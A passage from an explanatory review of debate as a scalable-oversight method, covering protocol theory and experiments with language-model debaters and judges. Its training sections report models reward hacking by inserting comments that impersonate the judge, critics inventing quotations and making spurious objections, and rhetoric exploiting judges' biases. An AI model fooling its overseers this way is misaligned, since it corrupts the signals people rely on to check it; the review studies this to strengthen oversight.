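Their method applies cross-examination to the judge's work. Any procedure for judging a debate can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates. A writes down the output of every gate, and B points to one that it says is wrong. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits to identify that gate, then three more for its output and two inputs. If the problem is a million bits long and the circuit has a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits. The paper gives a figure of around 20 for a problem this long, but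 that is the minimum for any problem of that length whose answer depends on every bit.

This reduces only how much the judge has to read. The debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power, so the honest one may still face a search that is infeasible in practice, and A has to write out the judge's circuit as well as the debate. The bits are also not human judgments. It is an open problem whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge has to ask people questions.

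### Replacing the second debater with random checks

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opposing debater because they worry that two models may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful. Single-prover interactive proofs are well established for computations with exact mathematical definitions, but they don't carry over to computations that query a black box such as human judgment. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no single-prover method can handle all such computations. If the conclusion depends on every query being answered correctly, the judge has to check all the answers.

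Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if any fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most efficient protocol for this case has three stages:

1. The prover works through the computation and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers. This prevents the prover from changing them later.
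2. The prover gives a short proof that the conclusion follows from those answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε of the answers at random and checks them with the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the judge has at most a 14% chance of missing all of them. This is the same random checking that works for robust arguments in debate. Because of the cryptography, the judge doesn't have to read the rest of the argument. The cryptography protects only against provers that run in polynomial time, though a slower version also works against provers with unlimited computing power. Another protocol needs only one question, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into this form, but a person can't, because the judge's question would be a random point in an algebraic field, which usually means nothing in ordinary language.

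| Protocol | Honest side's work | Questions to people | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, certain answers | About T log T | 1 | Debaters can write out all T steps |
| Debate, uncertain answers | About K²·T log T | About 20 million × K² | Small K |
| One prover, robust computation | Polynomial in the size of the computation | 2/ε | No fraction ε of wrong answers changes the result |

The single-prover protocol saves the compute an honest opponent would use, but the prover must still carry out the whole computation. The protocol also lacks debate's ability to handle fragile arguments. In the 10,000-line review, one bad line changes the verdict, so ε is below 1 in 10,000 and the judge would have to ask more than 20,000 questions. In a debate, the judge would need to ask only one question, because B points to the bad line.

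Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. Redundancy works against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one line. If each line gets 25 votes, falsifying 13 of them is enough to change the verdict on that line, and those 13 are about 1 in 19,000 of all the votes. Their opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, is fragile in the same way. Prover-estimator debate keeps the second debater but also needs a limit on fragility, which its designers call stability.

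All these protocols define correctness by people's answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead model reviewers who sometimes get a check wrong. They point out that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a reviewer gets 95% of checks right and rejects a claim after any failure, a true claim survives 20 checks only 36% of the time. A debate with one check avoids this accumulation of errors, but the dishonest debater may get to choose which step is checked, and can pick one that people tend to misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this kind of bias in their conference slides as a problem for future work.

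## Debate protocols that limit how fragile an argument may be

Doubly-efficient debate stops obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out every step, so its debates are longer than recursive ones. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, and the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of an argument is to be true, which is easier than finding the flaw. But an honest argument must be able to survive some errors in its parts, so a true claim can lose if every known argument for it is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026.

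### Betting on the direction of an error

Alice, the prover, defends an answer to a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, supplies probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims, and a fixed rule determines how their answers settle it.
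3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. The judge compares the probability that Bob first gave the current claim with the one that his new estimates imply. Alice wins an amount proportional to the gap if she bet on the right direction, and loses that amount if she bet on the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim as the new topic, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
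6. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice bets once more, and the payout depends on how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. The stakes grow in each round by a factor of ρ, the stability of the argument, which measures how much errors in the subclaims can grow when the rule combines them. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, the opening payment is 1/256, the stakes in the rounds are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake on the human verdict is 1.

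Suppose the true answer is yes, Alice says so, and Bob puts the probability at only 20%. This lowers Alice's expected opening payment by 0.8 × 1/256, or about 0.003. But because ρ is 4, Bob can stay consistent only if he gets at least one subclaim wrong by 20 percentage points, and Alice makes that subclaim the new topic. He must then be off by at least 5 points on one of its parts, and by 1.25 points in the round after that. The human judge catches this last error at full stake, and Bob loses 0.0125, four times what the lie saved him. He would lose the same amount by telling the truth sooner, since a gap of 80 points at a stake of 1/64 also comes to 0.0125.

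### A flaw that nobody can find

In the primality example, a dishonest debater who wrote 60 claims could leave an honest opponent with a million claims to search. Prover-estimator debate removes the need for this search. Bob knows that N is composite, so he gives the claim "N is prime" a probability of zero. When Alice claims that none of ten intervals contains a factor, he can't tell which of the ten claims is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice splits one interval into ten again, Bob gives each part 99%. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by splitting the intervals further.

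After six rounds, Bob gives the last subclaim a probability of 99.9999%. If Alice bets that this is too low, she wins a millionth of the stake in 999,999 cases out of a million and loses almost the whole stake in the remaining one. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she bet the other way. She would have earned the opening payment by admitting that N is composite.

The general proof relies on the same idea. Bob's probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice doesn't have the computing power to tell them apart from the truth. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post from June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving give a more familiar example, a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that its parts work, and Alice can't reliably identify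 one that is too low.

This defence fails if Alice knows more than Bob. If she made N herself by multiplying two primes, she can keep choosing the interval that contains a factor and betting that Bob's probability is too high. She then collects nearly the full stake after giving a false answer. When a commenter raised this kind of case, Irving replied that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". In the theorem, Bob has this knowledge because he can run Alice's strategy. Irving expects this guarantee to hold for two copies of similar models if Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.

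### Measuring fragility

An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most δ in the probabilities of all its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ·δ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the example of a judge who accepts a claim if most of the published studies in a field are correct and support it.

If 66 of 99 studies support the claim, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob could make the conclusion come out false every time by declaring a random 17 of the 66 wrong, which would misreport each supporting study about 26% of the time. The ratio of the two error rates, ρ, is then 66/17, or just under 4, and it approaches 4 for larger collections with two-thirds support. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single error overturns the majority. Bob can then get the conclusion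 wrong every time while misreporting each supporting study just 2% of the time, so ρ is 50.

The July 2026 correction concerned errors that occur together. The original definition considered only errors whose rate stays small for each subclaim, whatever the answers to the others. Suppose Bob may misreport each of the 66 studies 10% of the time. If he does so independently, he overturns the conclusion in about 1 case in 5,000. If he instead declares 17 random studies wrong together, he can overturn the conclusion in 39% of cases while still misreporting each study 10% of the time.

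The original definition therefore counted this argument as far more stable than it is against a dishonest opponent. It also required ρ to be below 1, so that errors would shrink as they passed from subclaims to the conclusion. The corrected definition allows for errors that occur together, and under it ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims.

### What the estimator has to spend

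The corrected theorem has two parts. In both, V is Alice's payoff, n is the length of the problem in bits, and η is a margin of error.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, for nearly all questions, there is a decomposition with stability ρ and Alice can answer every subclaim in it. Then on nearly all questions she can earn an average of V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
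- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff to V ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η. It takes a number of steps on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², each of which may run Alice's strategy once.

Soundness does not require a stable argument, so a dishonest Alice cannot raise this limit by making hers more fragile or obscure. The ratio of Bob's work to Alice's also no longer depends on how hard the flaw is to find, because the theorem measures Bob's work in runs of Alice's strategy.

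The bound on that ratio is still enormous. It has a factor of 2^(3q) because Bob's strategy has to represent a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for the 99 studies.

The margin η adds another large factor. It must be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), the most Alice gains from honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set it to ε/ρ^(d+1), which at equilibrium leaves Alice wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions. To get that below 5% with ρ = 4 and three rounds, η must be 1/25,600, so 1/η² is about 655 million. With ten subclaims per round, the bound is then about 7 × 10^18 runs of Alice's strategy, not counting the factors n and d² and an unstated constant. With three subclaims and a majority rule, ρ is 1.5 if all three are true, and the same calculation gives about 390 million runs.

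Each extra round multiplies this bound by roughly ρ² and the size of the full tree of subclaims by q. For long debates, the theorem therefore guarantees a saving over expanding the tree only if ρ² is smaller than q.

These figures are upper limits, and a real estimator might need far less. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to find him, so training would have to do that. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction requires the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure.

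### Choosing what to check by weight

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, replaced the estimates and bets with random sampling in October 2026. Their protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions it takes to check a claim. It is equal to ρ in the corrected definition of stability. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must imply what she has already said about the current claim, or she loses.
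2. Bob computes how fragile the argument is. If its fractional block sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, using weights from the same computation, and it becomes the new topic.

After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

To find the weights, Bob gives each subclaim a number of zero or more. The numbers must add up to at least 1 across any set of subclaims whose errors would together overturn the conclusion. Bob chooses numbers that meet this condition with the smallest possible total, which is called the fractional block sensitivity. He then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its number divided by the total.

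Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because the original trial was properly randomised and at least two of three laboratories replicated it. She says that the trial was sound and all three replications succeeded. An error about the trial or about any two replications would overturn her conclusion. The best weights are 1 for the trial and 1/2 for each replication, for a total of 2.5. Bob checks the subclaims in proportion to these weights, so he picks the trial 40% of the time and each replication 20% of the time. If the drug claim is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. Choosing among the four with equal probability would guarantee only 25%. Chen and colleagues, who check answers at random without a second debater, use equal weights, and Li and colleagues show that their robustness condition is a special case.

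If Alice is wrong about the current claim, the subclaims she got wrong must be enough to overturn her conclusion, so their numbers add up to at least 1. The numbers for all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the wrong ones with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of following the error to a false answer that a person can judge.

With 99 subclaims per round, ρ = 4 and three rounds, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims. A single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Bob never has to work out whether a subclaim is true. An honest Alice has more to do, because she must answer all 99 subclaims correctly in each round. If she can do that, she never loses.

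The table shows how the number of debates depends on the support for a claim, assuming claims at every level have equal support.

| Supporting studies, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the claim | ρ | Three-round debates for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 174 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | About 2,300 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | About 374,000 |

In the last row, Alice's case rests on 50³ = 125,000 final subclaims, so it would be cheaper to check them all.

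Bob's computation is easy for a majority vote, where every supporting study has the same weight. With a more complicated rule, as many as 2^q different sets of errors could overturn the result, so the rule has to be simple or q has to be small.

The number of rounds also needs a limit. The claim that none of q intervals contains a factor has a ρ of q, because a single error can overturn it. Alice can stay within a limit of 4 by splitting into four intervals at a time. For RSA-2048 this takes about 512 rounds, and Bob's chance of reaching the factor is 1 in 4^512.

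### What the guarantees cover

Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over a set of questions. If Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of them, the theorem still allows all her errors to be about the subject that matters most. The October protocol has a worst-case guarantee, so the 1-in-64 chance applies to each false answer separately.

The protocols also differ in what Bob needs to know about Alice. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so it may stop working when she changes hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice. In the October protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, the best choice whatever the opponent does, so Bob can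 use the same sampling method against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

However, a guarantee about the best strategy does not show that a model will learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't initially know how the judge decides and see one verdict per question. In some cases, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. On some problems, a learner that would make only m mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of m × k if the judge gets k debates wrong.

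Judging errors also make it harder for the October protocol to detect false claims. If people misjudge 1% of final subclaims, an honest Alice has only a 15% chance of winning all 190 debates. The judge would have to compare loss rates instead, which could be as close as 1% for a true claim and 2.5% for a false one.

Consistent bias is harder to deal with. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner considered people who always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could force Bob to contradict either the judge or his own earlier estimates. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said some protocols might be robust to certain forms of it.

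### Why sampling can't do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound that nearly matches their protocol. It applies to any method that treats human judgment as a black box, so that it can learn what people would say only by asking them. Suppose every step of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d questions. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, this is 58 questions, compared with about 190 debates for the protocol.

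For example, if a checker examines 10 of the 50 studies, each study has a 20% chance of being examined on average, so at least one has a chance of 20% or less. If that study is the only one that is wrong, then at least 80% of the time the checker sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true. The general proof applies this reasoning to sets of errors and to trees with many rounds.

The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. It also counts the questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting human judgments. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one question from the judge, but the bound still applies because Bob has to check every step.

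Getting past this limit would require knowing more about human judgment than the answers it gives. Classical proof systems can get past it for computer programs because the verifier can use the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgment. They also suggest making more use of Bob, who can solve the same problems as Alice but whose sampling method doesn't use that ability. Barnes describes a similar hope in the 2025 discussion. Some long, fragile arguments have a structure that the debaters understand well enough to see quickly which branch contains an error, as when a mathematician recognises that a proposed lemma is false. A protocol that could identify such arguments could accept them.

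### The price of rejecting fragile arguments

Until someone finds such a protocol, true claims with fragile arguments will lose. Long proofs are the clearest case. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every step is essential, grouping the steps differently can't make it less fragile. It takes about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of finding a single false step by sampling, so reading the whole proof would be quicker. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the October protocol accepts a proof in which every step is essential only if it has at most 64 steps.

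In prover-estimator debate, Bob can defeat a fragile argument by spreading his doubt across many subclaims. Suppose the protocol uses ρ = 4 and three rounds, and Alice's true claim needs all ten subclaims to be true in every round. Bob can say that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, without saying which. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only 10 percentage points, and the error shrinks to 1 point in the next round and 0.1 points in the last. Alice wins 0.001 from the human verdict but has already lost 0.004 at the start, so Bob benefits from lying.

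Li and colleagues argue that this drawback is acceptable because we should be suspicious of any argument that relies on vague human judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists who combine many studies already test for this kind of fragility by leaving out one study at a time to see how much the conclusion changes. Chen and colleagues, who needed a similar restriction for their protocol, argue that a result isn't very meaningful if a few mistaken human answers could change it.

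This defence is convincing for evidence like the studies. If people judge each study correctly 98% of the time, the chance that they get all 50 right in the narrow case is 36%. With 66 supporting studies, the chance of 17 or more mistakes is less than one in a trillion. The defence is weaker when people are extremely reliable at each step. At 99.999% accuracy, someone checking 1,000 steps gets every one right 99% of the time, so a fragile argument of that length can still be good evidence. A proof assistant can check such an argument if it is formal mathematics, but many careful arguments in engineering or law have no formal version.

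Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocols need stability to be useful but not to be safe, because a false claim fails with or without it. Their usefulness therefore depends on whether people can restate fragile arguments in a robust form. The first preprint proposed replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Under the corrected definition, this does not make a long proof less fragile, because a dishonest debater can still concentrate false votes on one step. With 25 votes on each of 1,000 steps, ρ for the whole argument rises from 1,000 to about 1,900.

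An honest debater needs evidence structured so that no small group of errors is decisive. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest broad test coverage, where no single test proves that the program works but many tests together make it likely. Not every question has such evidence. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who took part in the 2025 discussion, proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge can't see the proof, and a dishonest debater can offer a valid proof that the book doesn't use. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

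Evidence can also look more independent than it is. Suppose 40 of the 66 supporting studies use the same faulty dataset, and people who judge the studies one at a time don't notice the fault. They will approve all 40, and further sampling will only produce more approvals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that asking the judge more questions can't establish independence, and that safety depends on independence whenever an argument gets its stability from voting. The problem remains open, though *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by someone outside the field, tries to formalise it.

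## What experiments with language models show about honest debaters

The theorems don't establish whether language models will learn the honest strategies, or how much more work honest models will have to do than dishonest ones. Most experiments so far have given both sides the same model and the same number of words, so they show how often the side arguing for the truth wins when both put in roughly equal effort.

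### When the honest side can quote the evidence

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. A 2023 study led by Julian Michael found that debates between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found that debates between language models did help judges, who became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win such debates also helped. But in a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, debate did not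 consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

Arguing honestly takes little effort when the passage is hidden from the judge, because a debater with the right answer can often just find the relevant lines and quote them. The 2018 experiment with images of digits gave the honest side the same advantage.

A more recent experiment hid the evidence from the judge but let it check a few facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for 318 debates in total. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B one. The judge could query another model a fixed number of times to check whether the hidden text supported a statement.

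| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With no checks, the 70B judge sided with the honest debater 98% of the time. Some of this may come from the answers rather than the debates, since the judge never saw the two answers without a debate. In the one published example, only the correct answer cites specific figures.

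Limited checking made both judges worse in two ways. Sometimes the judge checked a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said it had paid but didn't mention a dispute, and the fact-checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed". This accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. Other times, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a yes, and concluded that the whole argument was better. This accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes.

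A better fact-checker would prevent some of the wrong rejections. Until then, an honest debater has to word every statement to pass a very literal check, while a dishonest one can benefit from a single true but irrelevant statement. More checks may eventually solve the problem. With 20 checks, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, though a judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would also have a 12% chance of making none.

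### How human judges respond

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of at most 100 words. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers chose groups in which about half the participants held a false belief about the general topic.

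The honest side had an advantage at equal effort, but accuracy was far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted from their human debates. Developers can get more reliable verdicts by paying more judges and using only the confident verdicts. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they reported at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so each usable verdict would require between three and four judges on average.

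In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Very weak judges may do better with a less adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested one in which two advisers resolve their differences step by step. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did about 3% worse than debate with stronger ones.

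Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used language models to generate 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side's speeches were rewritten to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit anchoring, which is giving too much weight to early information. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

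An honest debater can add length or jargon as easily as a dishonest one, so these techniques need not change the ratio of honest to dishonest effort. A debater who uses fallacies, however, is no longer arguing honestly. Judges could in principle discount such tricks, but only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using them.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of rhetoric, but the honest side always spoke first in two of the four mystery stories and always second in the other two. The difference could therefore mean that the stories in which it spoke first were easier.

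### Arguing for what the model believes

A debater assigned a false answer may believe it, in which case it isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each model's beliefs before it debated. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion and kept the 145 on which each of the four debaters answered consistently when the wording changed.

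All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model without being told what that model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may require more elaborate arguments, as it often does for people, but they are unsure whether this applies to models.

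They interpret the higher win rates as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a model defending its own belief may instead have won because the judge already agreed. The judge is also a language model and may share many of the debaters' moral views. It chose the same position in 84.5% of repeated simultaneous debates about a scenario, even as the debaters and their arguments changed. The experiment also couldn't show whether debate favours truth, since the questions had no established answers, and it didn't measure how much work each argument took.

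### What a single critique can do

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on problems where the judge can see everything. A strong model solves a problem, and a critic, a second copy of the model, says whether it agrees. The solver and critic then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the version without a critic, the solver defends its answer unopposed.

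The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepted every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378. The table shows the results from their companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added mathematics to the original tests of code and logic.

| Task and number of problems | Solver and judge | Solution only | Unopposed defence | One critique | Full debate |
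|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 120 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, 119 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths, 738 | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, 721 | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, 745 | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code, 976 | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
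| Code, 975 | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, 988 | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat an unopposed defence in five of the eight cases. In one of these, maths with the gpt-oss models, it did so only because the unopposed defence misled the judge, and debate scored no better than showing the judge the solution alone. In the other four, debate beat both alternatives, and a single critique did about as well as a full debate. A developer can therefore save compute by leaving out the rebuttals.

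Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They caution that this pattern comes from only five pairings in the original paper.

The results are less informative about whether honesty is easier, because no debater had to argue for something false. The critic could agree with the solver whenever it judged the solution correct. In the comments on the post, Michael objected that the format sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and that research on oversight should test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial.

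Their data do suggest that a false critique could be effective and take little effort to write. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains part of this drop. But if judges mostly follow the critic, a dishonest critic needs only one confident paragraph to mislead them.

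### What happens when debaters train to win

Training gives debaters many chances to learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution and set the reward.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training with the reference answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of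 the gap. The figures come from four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one with reference answers.

This improvement required more training. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters. All else being equal, the model would need about four times as many steps to change by the same amount. Roughly half of each batch also trained the critic instead of the solver. Using separate models for the two roles would double the memory needed. The extra resources are needed only during training, because developers keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post with the same title.

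Even when the solver was instructed to give wrong answers, training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem correctly was easier than persuading the judge to accept a wrong answer. The result was the same with and without a critic, so it isn't specifically a benefit of debate.

The critic had the opposite incentive whenever the solution was correct. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, although many of the solutions must have been right. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to going second, which lets it tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it got more reward for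 attacking them.

Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance. The limit changes the relative effort of honest and dishonest strategies, since a dishonest critic can no longer win by producing more text than the judge can handle. However, an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

The critic became less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. It invented quotations and falsely said the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply meant more work for the debaters, but it brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because their critics had never been trained to win and bluffed less.

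Other researchers have seen similar bluffing. In a concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections. When it had two turns, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still rose during training.

One of Kenton and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring how hard it is to persuade a judge honestly. They stopped training the solver and used the reference answers to train the critic in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from. Nobody ran the matching test in which a critic is rewarded for convincing the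 judge of the wrong verdict, so we can't say whether that would have been easier to learn.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

The protocols designed to stop obfuscated arguments have had much less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used QuALITY questions to train models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the prover bets against the estimator's probabilities. They mainly used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, with larger models judging the final subclaims. They report that the debaters converged to degenerate strategies and conclude that incentives that work in theory do not reliably lead to strategies that models can learn.

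Guan and Hou's results don't support such a broad conclusion. Training lasted up to 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates. By their measure, it barely changed from the original model, so we can't say it converged to any strategy, degenerate or otherwise. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator put every probability near 50% even though it could read the passage. Runs with 3B and 8B models also showed no clear learning, but the 8B run took four days to complete 120 rounds.

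Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the likely causes. They trained the estimator to match the judge's labels directly, not to win bets against the prover. The experiment shows that small models with little training can't play the game well, but it leaves open whether the game rewards honesty among more capable players.

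### The cost ratio remains unmeasured

Nobody appears to have given honest and dishonest debaters different compute budgets to measure how much the honest side needs to win, which is the central quantity in the theory. Nobody appears to have planted obfuscated arguments in debates between language models either. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they built no test with hidden flaws. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the question of which of their protocols would work with real models as an open problem.

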